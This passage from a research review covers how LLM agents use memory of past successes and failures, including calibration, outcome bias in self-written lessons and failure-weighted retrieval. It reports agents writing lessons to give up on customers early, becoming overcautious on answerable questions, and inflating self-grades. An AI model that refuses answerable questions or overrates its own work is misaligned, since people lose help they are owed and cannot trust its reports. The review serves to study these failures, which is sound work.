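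Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite trend when they had models estimate their chance of success partway through coding tasks. Between a quarter and three-quarters of the way through, the average estimate fell from 67% to 47% for GPT-5.2 Codex, from 87% to 67% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 58% to 17% for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude ended up underconfident, since it succeeded 27% of the time. The prompt asked the models to consider signs of confusion, which may have encouraged doubt. The drop wasn't very informative, because estimates fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs.

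The kind of text an agent adds to its context may affect its confidence more than the amount does. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared a small model, Qwen2.5 3B, with and without tools. They looked only at questions that every version of the model got wrong, so differences in accuracy couldn't explain differences in confidence. On one set of factual questions, average confidence in the wrong answers was 88% without tools, 90% with web search, and 95% after extra training in using search. On a set of maths problems, it fell from 97% without tools to 91% with a tool that runs code, and to 89% after training in using that tool.

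Xuan and colleagues suggest that noisy search results encourage unwarranted certainty, while running code gives definite feedback. Retrieved episodes are more like search results, because they supply text on the right topic but don't test the current answer. The experiment is therefore relevant to memory, but web pages aren't records of an agent's own past, and a model with only 3 billion parameters may react to them differently from current models.

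### Confidence based on a track record

Memory can also reduce overconfidence if the agent uses it to look up how often it was right. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces XConf, a method that uses memory this way. It stores past tasks, each with the model's stated confidence, the graded outcome, and a lesson the model wrote after seeing the outcome.

After solving a new task, the model reflects on its solution and states its confidence. A program then finds the 50 episodes most similar in both task and stated confidence, and calculates the percentage the model got right. If the model states 90% confidence but got only 30 of those 50 episodes right, its success rate is 60%. The model also reads some of the episodes, names any mistake it keeps making, and states its confidence again. XConf averages this revised confidence with the success rate, so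 if the revised confidence is 70%, the final estimate is 65%.

The researchers tested four models on nine sets of tasks, from multiple-choice questions to software repair. They compared XConf with a standard method that has the model answer ten times and measures how often the answers agree. XConf's ranking score was at least as good in 23 of 24 comparisons. Its calibration error was much lower, and it needed only one answer instead of ten. On agent tasks, excluding the 10% of episodes with the lowest confidence raised the success rate by up to 8.7 points. Calibration kept improving as the store grew.

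An agent can also learn from past outcomes through training. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-weight model on simulated household tasks and rewarded it for accurate confidence. With c as the stated confidence and Y equal to 1 for success and 0 for failure, the main reward was

1 − (c − Y)²

If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, stating 90% confidence scores an average of 0.67, while stating 60% scores 0.76, the highest possible average. Training reduced the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The model mainly learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would succeed. This method changes the model's weights and uses no memory store, so it shows that past outcomes can improve calibration, but not that retrieving them does.

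Both methods need a fair record of failures. If the system had stored only half of the 20 failures in the example above, the estimated success rate would be 75% instead of 60%. With a store that keeps only correct runs, like EHRAgent's strictly filtered one, XConf's calculation would always give 100%. Inflated self-grades would also make the estimate too high.

This bias follows from the arithmetic when a program calculates the success rate. These results did not measure whether a model becomes more confident just from reading mostly successful episodes, so that remains an inference. People who remember their results as better than they were tend to be more overconfident, but a model may treat four successful episodes as instructions and draw no conclusion about how often it succeeds. A direct test would give the same agent the same tasks and the same number of equally relevant episodes,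 vary only how many of the episodes were failures, and ask for its confidence before each attempt.

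## Do remembered failures correct an agent or mislead it?

Adding failures to a memory store that holds mostly successes helped in several experiments. But a failed run rarely shows what went wrong, so a model has to guess the cause before it can write a lesson. Sometimes there is nothing to correct, because a good method failed by chance.

### Where failures helped

In *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026) ran an agent on a simulated phone with 12 apps. After each of 244 tasks, GPT-5 mini received the result and wrote a lesson about why the agent had succeeded or failed. The researchers then ran the agent three times on each of 76 new tasks, which used the same apps but different contacts, files and calendars. For each new task, another model picked the 20 most relevant lessons and added them to the agent's prompt.

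| Source of lessons | Search tasks solved | Execution tasks solved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 53.6% | 43.1% | 48.3% |
| Successes only | 47.6% | 52.1% | 49.9% |
| Failures only | 67.9% | 50.0% | 58.9% |
| Both | 60.7% | 51.4% | 56.1% |

Lessons from failures raised an agent's success on search tasks by 14.3 points, and lessons from successes raised it on execution tasks by 9.0 points. Allard and colleagues suggest that failures help an agent search by ruling out strategies that don't work, while successes give it sequences of actions to repeat. The evidence about search is stronger. The agent succeeded in 17 more of the 84 search runs with failure lessons than with success lessons, though those runs covered only 28 different tasks. On execution tasks, it succeeded in three more of the 144 runs with success lessons than with failure lessons.

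Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, using Minecraft crafting tasks and simulated science experiments. The agent did better with lessons from failed runs alone than with lessons from successful runs alone, and best with both. It could already solve most such tasks without memory, so there were probably fewer failed runs than successful ones, which makes the advantage of learning from failures more impressive.

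Average scores can hide the tasks that an agent fails because of its memory. Lee and colleagues therefore report Gain, the share of tasks failed without memory that are solved with it, and Regression, the share of tasks solved without memory that are failed with it. When an agent saw only the lessons, without the runs behind them, Regression was highest if every lesson came from a failed run, at 9.3% on crafting and 9.4% on science. In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run wrongly ruled out a procedure that a lesson from a successful run recommended. The agent saw both lessons, followed the wrong one and failed.

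Those rates look worse than they are because an agent's results vary from run to run. Across the paper's eight test sets, an agent rerun without memory failed an average of 9.7% of the tasks it normally solved. A Regression of just over 9% may therefore be ordinary variation, even if some of the failure lessons were wrong.

*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* looks more closely at how lessons from success and lessons from failure change an agent's behaviour. GPT-5.5 handled vaguely worded requests that each required it to find several tools with a search function. After every 20 tasks, the model updated its lists of lessons about what had worked and what hadn't, without seeing the right answers. The researchers tested each kind of memory on 720 tasks.

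| Memory | Share of needed tools the agent called | Share of tool calls that were correct | Turns per task | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 50.5% | 6.1 | 68.1% |
| Failure lessons | 73.9% | 49.0% | 6.3 | 71.0% |
| Success lessons | 72.2% | 56.2% | 5.4 | 72.2% |
| Both | 74.5% | 53.7% | 5.5 | 73.2% |

Failure lessons mainly made the agent more thorough, and success lessons mainly made it more efficient. In one task that required ten pieces of information, the agent without memory ran one generic search and chose 20% of the tools it needed. With either kind of lesson, it chose 80% of them and made 16 tool calls, but it took ten turns with failure lessons and five with success lessons.

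Agents with any of the three memories gave significantly more correct answers than agents with no memory, but the differences among the three could be due to chance. The combined memory could also hold 20 lessons instead of 10, so its small lead may come from having more lessons rather than both kinds.

### Repairing one task without improving on the next

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found much less benefit under harsher conditions. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, agents started with an empty memory and learned only from failed runs, without being told that the runs had failed. For each model, the researchers picked tasks that it had failed on all three attempts. After each memory update, the agent retried the failed task, and at intervals the researchers tested it on tasks it had never seen.

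Lessons from remembered failures often helped agents succeed at the task they had originally failed, but rarely helped with new tasks, where performance sometimes declined. This held for three memory systems, including ReasoningBank, and extending the series of household tasks to 800 didn't change it.

The researchers then read the lessons by hand. On household tasks with one of the memory systems, Qwen3.5 27B identified the wrong cause in 39% of updates and wrote harmful advice in 36%. The rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, were 31% and 24%. In one example, a technical support agent wrote itself a lesson to stop troubleshooting and pass the customer on after three unsuccessful explanations, even if untried repairs remained. Some of these mistakes are understandable, since a model that hasn't identified a run as a failure may well describe the steps that caused the failure as good.

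Wrong diagnoses were only part of the problem, because even correct lessons were too closely tied to the tasks they came from. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons they had verified as correct, agents repaired more of the original tasks in all five set-ups. On new tasks, the final scores in four of the five were no better than with no memory.

Learning from successful runs improved performance on new tasks considerably more than learning from failed ones. The comparison is somewhat biased against failures, because the successes came from tasks the model always solved and the failures from tasks it never solved. An agent may learn little from a task far beyond its ability. Allard and colleagues' agent solved about half of its tasks without memory, so many of its failures were presumably near misses, which are easier to diagnose. Telling the agents which runs had failed helped only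 a little, so the missing labels don't explain the difference.

A lesson may also fail to prevent the mistake it describes. *DeepEdu-F* (2026) reports that an agent that added lessons as it worked failed 142 of 500 tasks. Of those failures, 115 (81%) were followed by another with a closely similar description and diagnosis. The paper gives no comparable figure for an agent without lessons, so the lessons may still have prevented other failures.

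How an agent stores a failure also matters. In *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mix of ordinary questions and questions with no valid answer, such as ones about people who don't exist. Failures were useful when stored as general principles, while successes were more useful as short descriptions of what the agent had done. This fits the earlier comparison, where failures helped ReasoningBank, which stores lessons, but hurt Agent Workflow Memory, which stores routines.

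Memory can also make an agent too cautious. In one question set, DeepSeek-V3.2 responded acceptably to 61% of the unanswerable questions when given a written hint about such questions. Adding a memory of lessons from past runs raised this to 88%, but the share of answerable questions the model got right fell from 45% to 38%.

### A lesson from bad luck

A model can describe a failure accurately and still draw the wrong lesson from it if the failure was due to chance. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) measured how often this happens, using made-up tasks in which the right choice was known. The analysis plan was public before any of the main data existed.

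One of the tasks is a recurring backup that either of two tools, Ellery and Aldous, can do. A log lists the last 365 runs of each tool. Ellery succeeded in 309 (85%) and Aldous in 196 (54%). They cost the same, and according to the log, failures are independent, one-off events. Nakayashiki scripted the most recent run, in which an agent read the log, sensibly chose Ellery, and got a temporary error.

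Qwen 3.8 Max then wrote a lesson about this run, using ReasoningBank's instruction for failed runs. The lesson was to switch to the other backup tool in the same run whenever one fails. A fresh session of Qwen received the log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and had to name the tool it would call first in a new run. It chose Aldous, explaining that Ellery had just failed and citing the lesson's advice to fall back on the alternative. When an irrelevant note replaced the lesson, Qwen chose Ellery and cited the success rates.

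One more failure lowers Ellery's success rate only from 84.7% to 84.4%, but switching to Aldous raises the chance of failure from 15% to 46%. The lesson was reasonable advice for a run already in progress, but Qwen applied it to the start of a new one.

Nakayashiki repeated this with 256 tasks and 11 models. Each task had four versions of the last run, in which the agent had used either the better or the worse tool and had either succeeded or failed. Each model wrote its own lessons and then chose a tool with different notes in its prompt, which produced 90,084 valid answers.

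After a chance failure of the better tool, models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time if they had the lesson from that failure. They chose it 0.4% of the time with an irrelevant note, and also 0.4% with a lesson from a run in which the better tool had succeeded. A reported failure might change a model's choice even without a lesson, so Nakayashiki subtracts the change that occurs with the irrelevant note:

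effect of the lesson = (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points

The two figures of 0.1 are the rates after the better tool succeeded. The lesson misled models only in combination with the reported failure. When models read the same lesson after a report that the better tool had worked, they chose the worse one only 0.2% of the time.

The average hides large differences between models. The table shows how often each model chose the worse tool after the better one failed by chance. The last two columns cover lessons the model wrote under changed instructions.

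| Model | Standard lesson | Irrelevant note | Lesson that judges the decision | Lesson from a neutral instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 4.3% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 0% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 0% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 0% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 0% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
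| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1% | 0% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6% | 0.4% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote in one lesson that "one failure is expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the better tool. In a task where failures were independent, according to the log, Grok 4.7 wrote that "historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check".

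A developer couldn't find the harmful lessons by searching for the name of the worse tool. That name appeared in 67% of the lessons Opus wrote after chance failures, but Opus never chose the tool. None of Grok's lessons named it, yet Grok still switched to that tool in about a tenth of the tasks. Testing whether a model obeys planted instructions wouldn't have revealed the problem either. When the note was a bare order to use the worse tool, Kimi K3 never complied and Grok complied in 4 of 1,024 answers, yet both followed lessons they had written themselves.

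The lesson increased choices of the worse tool by 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent, and by 18.1 points in the other half. Without that statement, a recent failure could mean that the tool is still down, so switching isn't clearly a mistake. Still, the lesson gave the model no new evidence about the tools, and models given an irrelevant note almost never switched. The two halves used different tasks, so the statement may not have caused the difference.

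Lucky successes, by contrast, had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to succeed, models chose it 0.4% of the time with the resulting lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests two reasons but tested neither. First, after a failed run, ReasoningBank instructs the writer to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it, which presupposes a mistake. Second, after a lucky success, the log contains evidence against the worse tool.

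Most agents don't have a log like that, so this result doesn't show that lucky successes are harmless in general. The robot that made late adjustments to a pen, for example, was following a misleading lesson from a success.

### Changing how the model writes the lesson

Outcome bias means blaming a sound decision for an unlucky result. Nakayashiki tried to prevent it by adding three sentences to the writing instruction. These sentences instructed the model to judge the decision only by what the agent knew beforehand, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. With this change, the agent chose the worse tool 7.5% of the time, down from 11.6%.

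A second version used the same neutral wording after successes and failures and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%. Because this version changed two things, it's unclear which of them helped. Neither version worked for every model, and Mistral Large 4 hardly improved with either.

Both instructions may also have a drawback that the experiment couldn't reveal, because every failure in it was meaningless. If a tool had really broken, an agent whose lessons always recommend changing nothing would keep using it, much as the agent with append-only memory kept using the old tool after the correct one changed in Zhou and colleagues' simulation.

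The study covers one lesson, read once, in an invented task with two options, and the models named a tool but didn't run it. The effect might be weaker or stronger in a memory store with dozens of lessons. Because each model read only its own lessons, the results don't show whether Qwen writes worse lessons than Claude or reads them less critically.

Nor does the study measure how often real agents meet this situation, but chance failures are hard to avoid. A tool that works 85% of the time fails at least once in ten runs with a probability of

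1 − 0.85^10 = 80%

and a system that writes a lesson after every failure will write one each time. If the agent then avoids the tool, the hot stove effect can make the mistake permanent.

### Warnings at the wrong moment

Text about failures can lower performance even if it contains no advice. Wang, An and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Cost of Failure* with a small model, Qwen3 8B, on simulated household tasks. The model solved 40.1% of the tasks in which it made no invalid moves. It solved 6.7% of the tasks in which failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text in its history. Much of this gap probably reflects task difficulty, since hard tasks cause more errors and are also solved less often.

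To separate the effect of the failures themselves from the effect of a longer history, the researchers paused runs partway through and continued them from copies that differed only in the recorded history. They inserted one to three failed actions with error messages into some copies, and the same number of neutral steps of equal length into others. The failures lowered the success rate by 4.3 to 8.8 points, and the neutral steps lowered it by 0.9 to 5.9. In matched pairs, failures lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points more than neutral steps did. With three inserted steps, about two-thirds of the drop caused by failures came from the extra length alone.

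These failures came from the current task and contained no useful lessons for the agent, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of stored lessons. It is still a reason to be careful about pasting an old failed trajectory into a prompt, because the trajectory contains the same kind of text.

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, tested stored warnings directly. They ran ACE, a memory system that collects advice in a growing list called a playbook, with another small model, Qwen3.5 9B. In these tests, the lessons about failures did more harm than good on average. Deleting them raised the agent's average reward in a simulated online shop from 0.335 to 0.391, and raised the share of steps it completed on recorded web tasks from 0.562 to 0.643.

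Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a lesson from a failure applies only under certain conditions. Advice to broaden a search, for example, is useful only when the search keeps finding nothing. An agent that always has this advice in its prompt must decide at every step whether it applies, and it often decides wrongly. In one shopping task, the agent found a matching product, but its recovery rules kept it comparing alternatives, and it never bought anything.

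Their system, Sentry, keeps such lessons out of the prompt until they are needed:

1. At each step, a model checks the agent's latest action and its five most recent steps for signs of trouble, such as a loop or a claim that nothing on the page supports.
2. If it finds a problem, the program retrieves up to five lessons about the same kind of failure and uses them to guide the next step.
3. The model then watches the next ten steps to see whether the agent has recovered, without access to the task's score.
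4. If the agent has recovered, the program stores a new lesson about how.

One experiment compared different uses of the same fixed playbook. In the shop, the agent earned a reward of 0.251 with no playbook and 0.364 when lessons appeared only after a matching failure. The reward fell to 0.296 when the whole playbook was also in the prompt throughout. On the web tasks, the corresponding scores were 0.533, 0.651 and 0.599. The lessons helped in both settings, but keeping the whole playbook in the prompt removed part of the benefit.

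Some of that loss may come from prompt length rather than from the failures. A permanent playbook makes every prompt longer, and in *The Cost of Failure* even neutral text lowered success. Ji and colleagues didn't test a neutral text of the same length. Deleting ACE's failure lessons also shortened the prompt, so length may explain some of that result too.

Two other results support their point about timing. In 200 cases where Sentry detected a problem, the researchers continued the run both with and without its help. The agent recovered within ten steps in 60.5% of cases with help and 33.5% without, and its final score was higher with help in 74 cases and lower in 25. When they removed the check on whether help was needed and gave guidance at regular points even if nothing was wrong, the agent's reward in the shop fell to 0.136, below the 0.170 it earned with no help.

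The GPT-5.5 agent in *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* benefited from its failure lessons even though every prompt included the whole list. A stronger model may be better at ignoring warnings that don't apply. The agent's failure lessons also seem to have been more general, such as advice to split a request into parts and follow up on whatever is missing, which is useful in almost any task that needs several tools.

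### Rare failures with a large effect

These experiments cover what happens after a failure reaches the model. Storage filters and success bonuses still keep many failures from getting that far, so a system can store and retrieve too few failures while the model gives too much weight to the ones it receives.

These errors don't cancel out, because they affect different tasks. Take a tool that works 85% of the time, and suppose again that failures come back at 30% of the rate of successes. Failures then make up about 5% of what the agent recalls:

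0.15 × 0.3 / (0.85 + 0.15 × 0.3) = 0.045 / 0.895 = 5%

If the agent draws four records independently, all four are successes 81% of the time. The tool then looks perfect, and the agent has no reason to prepare for an error. The other 19% of the time, the agent sees at least one failure and may abandon a tool that is still its best option. An average over all tasks could look reasonable even if the agent was too confident on most of them and too cautious on the rest.

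Successes can influence an agent less than their number in a store suggests. A lesson from a success often recommends what the agent would have done anyway, so 50 such lessons may not change a single decision, whereas one lesson from a failure usually recommends doing something different. This applies mainly to tasks the agent can already handle. On tasks it can't yet do, a successful example can change its behaviour a great deal, as it did for EHRAgent and for the robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra.

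Giving the model an accurate record of past results reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Nakayashiki showed models the exact number of successes for both tools when they chose. The models nearly always chose correctly when the record came with an irrelevant note. When it came with a lesson from one unlucky run instead, Qwen picked the worse tool in 100 of 256 tasks.

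## What happens when retrieval is rebalanced toward failures?

A designer who thinks an agent retrieves too few of its failures can add points to those failures' retrieval scores, the reverse of the success bonus in *Robota-Embed*. The most direct test of this comes from mobile phone network researchers, who tried a failure bonus in the tutorial on cognitive biases in network agents. A follow-up paper worked out the theory.

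### Two agents with a shared memory

In the simulation, two agents negotiate over a mobile network. One controls the radio bandwidth and tries to save energy by using less of it. The other controls the processor speed of a nearby computer and tries to keep delays short. The delay must stay under 10 milliseconds. The agents, both run by Gemini 2.5 Flash, take turns proposing a pair of settings for up to eight rounds. They first test each proposal on a digital twin, a model of the network that predicts delay and energy use.

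In one negotiation without memory, the digital twin predicted a delay of 10.87 ms for a bandwidth of 20 MHz and a combined processor speed of 30 GHz, so the radio agent couldn't propose that combination. The other agent offered 40 MHz and 45 GHz, with a delay of 3.91 ms and a power use of 20 watts. The radio agent countered with 30 MHz, which raised the delay to 7.27 ms but cut the power to 15 watts, and the other agent accepted.

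With memory, the system stores the traffic, the settings and the outcome of each negotiation. It counts a negotiation as a failure if the delay exceeded the limit or the agents never agreed.

### The failure bonus

The retrieval score is

S = α × similarity + β × exp(−θ × age) + δ (only if the episode failed)

with α = 1, β = 0.5, θ = 5 and δ = 1. Similarity is the number of keywords that the episode and the current situation share, divided by the number of different keywords in the two together. Age counts past negotiations, and the agents receive the five episodes with the highest scores.

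The formula multiplies age by 5, whereas the published code divides it by 5. With the formula, the recency factor is exp(−5), or 0.007, after a single negotiation, so recency would hardly matter. With the code, the factor is 0.82 after one negotiation and 0.14 after ten, and it halves about every 3.5 negotiations. The tutorial calls the half-life moderate, which fits the code, so the experiments probably used the slower decay.

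The bonus for failures is as large as the score for a perfect keyword match. A success from ten negotiations ago that shares half its keywords with the current situation scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.57. A failure with no keywords in common scores at least 1, however old it is, so it ranks higher. The code also subtracts points from episodes too close to the opening offer, and the full procedure favours a varied selection, both of which can keep some failures from being selected.

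### What changed

| | No memory | Ordinary memory | Rebalanced memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes retrieved per failure | – | 4.89 | 0.91 |
| Average age of retrieved episodes, in negotiations | – | 3.3 | 10.1 |
| Median energy saving | 12.5% | 27.4% | 38.3% |

Ordinary memory returned an average of 0.8 failures among the five episodes retrieved each time, and rebalanced memory returned 2.6. The two memories differed in more than the bonus, so the table doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. In a separate test that removed only the bonus, repeated violations and unresolved negotiations rose by 35%. The tutorial doesn't give the counts behind that figure, and they could be small.

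The ratios and energy savings come from 30 negotiations. In another run of 50, the energy advantage almost disappeared, with median savings of 50.0% for ordinary memory and 51.3% for rebalanced memory. The agents failed to agree nine times without memory, seven times with ordinary memory and twice with rebalanced memory. The drop from seven to two is encouraging, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time.

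The 50-negotiation run also suggests that the bonus kept retrieving the same two failures. With rebalanced memory, the agents retrieved 1.78 successes per failure, so 36% of the retrieved episodes were failures. But only two of the 50 negotiations (4%) had failed, and none had broken the delay limit. If the memory held only these negotiations, the two failures took up an average of 1.8 of the five places, so the agents saw both nearly every time.

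This could also explain why the retrieved episodes were older. The researchers credit the slower decay and the preference for variety, and believe the change let the agents learn from a broader history. But the two failures happened early in the run, so they would have been about 24 negotiations old on average when the agents retrieved them. If 36% of the retrieved episodes were that old and the rest were as recent as in ordinary memory, the average age would be about 11, close to the actual 10.1, so most of the apparent breadth may have come from those two failures.

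### Measuring the bias

The follow-up paper treats memory as a sampling device and measures how far its sample is from a representative one. Let q(x) be the probability of retrieving episode x, and p(x) its probability in a reference sample that the designer considers fair. The Retrieval Bias Index is the divergence between them:

index = sum over episodes of q(x) × log(q(x) / p(x))

It is zero if the two match and grows as they diverge. The paper divides it into three parts. The temporal part covers the age of the episodes, the confirmation part covers the balance of successes and failures, and the availability part covers episodes so easy to retrieve that they crowd out others.

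The confirmation part needs only the two shares. With 4.89 successes per failure, 83% of retrieved episodes are successes. If the reference is half and half, the index for outcomes is

0.83 × log(0.83 / 0.5) + 0.17 × log(0.17 / 0.5) = 0.24

using natural logarithms. At 0.91 successes per failure it falls to 0.001.

The follow-up found that removing confirmation bias can make availability bias much worse, as one would expect if the same few failures keep being retrieved. A single total for bias can hide this trade-off. The follow-up also found that temporal bias was the larger problem in this network, which counts against the assumption that agents mainly over-recall their successes.

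The rebalanced memory's index was 12.7 times lower than that of a memory that ranks by recency. This comparison favors the rebalanced memory, because its designers tuned it toward the same reference that the index uses. The designers also compared six kinds of memory, and agents using the rebalanced one came closest to an ideal bargain.

The paper also proves a limit on how much harm the bias can do. With a perfect digital twin, biased retrieval can raise the rate of violations by at most

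√(index / 2)

At an index of 0.24, the theorem guarantees only that violations rise by no more than 34 percentage points. Guaranteeing a rise of no more than one point would require an index of 0.0002. The paper acknowledges that the theorem's limit is too loose to use as a guarantee when bias is high.

### Why a bonus multiplies the odds

The theory also shows how large a bonus should be. Suppose the program draws episodes at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(S/T). As in the analysis of self-grades, a small T means that it nearly always picks the highest scores. Adding δ to a failure's score changes its weight to

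exp((S + δ)/T) = exp(S/T) × exp(δ/T)

Every failure's weight grows by the same factor, while the weights of successes stay the same. The total changes too, but it cancels out when we divide the chance of drawing a failure by the chance of drawing a success:

new odds of a failure = old odds × exp(δ/T)

Statisticians call this an exponential tilt. To go from 4.89 successes per failure to 0.91, the odds of a failure must grow by a factor of 4.89/0.91, or about 5.4. This requires a bonus of T × log(5.4), or about 1.7T. Equal shares of successes and failures would require a bonus of about 1.6T.

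The network agents received the top five episodes instead of a random draw, so this calculation doesn't reproduce their result. In a strict ranking, a small bonus may change nothing until it moves a failure into the top five.

The simple rule also assumes that the rest of the score is unrelated to success. If an agent improves over time, most of its failures are old, so a recency term already lowers their scores. A bonus chosen with the formula would then be too small.

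### No bonus can retrieve what isn't there

Rebalancing cannot retrieve failures that were never stored, so a factor of 5.4 has no effect on a store without any. If a store contains n failures, the program can retrieve at most n different ones, however large the bonus is. For example, if it retrieves five different episodes from a store with one failure, at least four of them are successes.

A retrieval bonus for failures has no effect if the store keeps only successes, and it loses its effect over time if a deletion rule removes failures. The follow-up paper recommends reserving part of the store for failures. Even then, an agent that rarely fails will have few failures stored, and a large bonus will make it retrieve the same ones repeatedly, whether or not they are relevant.

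### Which sample is fair?

The index depends on the reference sample. Measured against equal shares of successes and failures, ordinary memory scores 0.24, and the bonus removes nearly all of that bias. But suppose that 83% of the agents' negotiations had really succeeded. Measured against that true record, ordinary memory has no confirmation bias, and the bonus introduces a bias of 0.33.

The right mix of successes and failures depends on what the agent has to estimate. To estimate how often a method works, it needs both in their true proportions. If it retrieves failures at 30% of the rate of successes, as in the earlier example, a bonus of 1.2T for failures restores those proportions. To find the lowest safe bandwidth, the agent needs examples from both sides of the limit, so equal numbers make more sense. But four examples split evenly would make a tool that works 85% of the time appear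 to work only half the time. A system that retrieves balanced examples should therefore give the agent the true success rate separately.

The follow-up paper calls the reference a deliberate design choice. It describes balanced sampling as suitable for stable conditions and recommends references that adapt when the network changes. A fixed bonus doesn't adapt, so it keeps promoting an old failure after someone has fixed the cause. It also promotes a chance failure as strongly as a meaningful one, even though a lesson from one unlucky run can lead an agent to avoid its best tool.

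*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) describes a simple way to limit the share of failures an agent retrieves. Its agent plays games and retrieves eight past positions similar to the current one. The program takes about four from cases that ended well and four from the rest, ranking each group by similarity. If one group runs short, the other fills the gap. This reserves about half the places for successes, so an irrelevant failure can't displace a relevant success from that half, but the agent still gets about four bad cases even when it needs none.

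In Anti-Persistence, a design by Wang and colleagues, the agent chooses between warnings from failures and plans from successes based on how well each worked on similar tasks. For example, it can use warnings for household tasks and plans for shopping tasks if those worked best before.

*UpliftMem* (2026) learns to score a whole set of retrieved memories by how much the set improves the agent's performance, and does not try to make the set representative. This is closer to what most users want, but it requires many runs of the task, because the system observes results only for the sets it tries. The agent also couldn't use a set chosen this way to estimate how often a method fails.

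### A remembered failure can encourage the same mistake

These methods change which episodes the model sees, but a model may not learn the right thing from a failure. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution*, Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on individual decisions. After each task, a model picked out important steps, judged whether each was a good or bad decision, and wrote a note about it. The researchers then returned the agent to the same decision, with and without the note, and compared the probabilities it gave to its possible actions.

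Most notes had almost no effect on the agent's decisions, but some made the agent more likely to repeat a bad decision they described or less likely to repeat a good one. A retrieval bonus for notes about failures would promote harmful warnings as much as useful ones.

Their system, Anchor, stores a note about a failure only if it changes the probabilities noticeably and also makes the failed action less likely or moves another action to the top. With Qwen3.5 27B on new household tasks, the results were:

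| Notes in memory | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| About good decisions only | 86.8% |
| About bad decisions only | 83.8% |
| Both | 96.3% |

Adding failures to a memory of successes raised the success rate by almost ten points, once the system had checked the failures' effect. A version that checked only the size of a note's effect, not its direction, did much worse. The reported improvement implies that it solved about 75% of tasks. The check is crude, however. On household tasks it uses only the beginning of the action, usually the verb, so it can't distinguish a note that leads the agent to put a plate in the sink from one that leads it to put the plate in the bin.

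Search agents have a similar problem with evidence against a hypothesis they start with. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which agents were given a hypothesis before they searched a balanced set of sources. A wrong hypothesis lowered accuracy by as much as 43.5 points. GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol tended to go wrong when they searched, and Qwen3-Next when it chose which results to open. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax mostly went wrong after opening the opposing sources. Instructions to look for contrary evidence could make agents open more of it without making their answers more accurate. Rebalanced retrieval would presumably do little for a model that already sees the contrary evidence and discounts it.

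*RRM* (2026) describes a memory for questions that involve both text and images. The system stores lessons from successful and failed runs separately and sets stricter conditions for using those from failures. Its reason is that a successful run has shown that its search strategy can work, while a failed run gives only a hypothesis about what went wrong. A failure bonus instead favors the less certain lessons.

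### Outside the simulator

A failure in the network simulation is more informative than a failed run in most tasks because it rules out a whole range of settings. The follow-up paper proves that, in its model of the network, more bandwidth or processing power never raises the risk of breaking the delay limit. So if 25 MHz of bandwidth and 30 GHz of processing power are too slow for certain traffic, every lower pair of settings is too slow too.

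The follow-up also replaced the language model with a fixed decision rule, so its results show how a bonus changes retrieval and how that rule responds, but not how a language model would respond to the same episodes.

Some evidence comes from other settings. *MemArbiter* (2026) tests a memory that adjusts what it shows the agent after a failed action. With a small memory budget, agents using this memory repeated failed actions 26.7% of the time, compared with 47.1% for ordinary retrieval and 80.8% for a memory based on recency. With a 50% larger budget, the rate fell to 20.7% for the adjusting memory and rose slightly for the other two. The paper treats this as an association because the results don't show that the response to failure caused the improvement. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) let agents reuse their immediately preceding attempt and found that they learned from their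 own failures in some environments, but not consistently.

The biggest obstacle outside a simulator may be knowing which episodes failed. The simulated network measures the delay, whereas Shaji and colleagues' robot agents labelled their memories by whether they believed they had succeeded. Suppose an agent has 80 good runs and 20 failed ones, and grades them as accurately as the database agent that approved 90% of its right answers and 76% of its wrong ones. It would mark about 5 of the failed runs and 8 of the good ones as failures. More than 60% of the episodes that receive the bonus would then be successes, and the agent would still treat the other 15 failures as examples to follow.

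## How can an error be traced to memory?

Changing what an agent retrieves tends to help with some tasks and hurt with others, and an average score shows only the net effect. Lee and colleagues tested ExpeL, an older memory system that writes rules from past runs, on 200 Minecraft crafting tasks. With ExpeL, the agent solved an average of 16 of the 75 tasks it had failed without memory, and failed an average of 16 of the 125 it had solved. The overall score hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at the score would have concluded that the memory had no effect.

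### Gain, Regression and the rerun baseline

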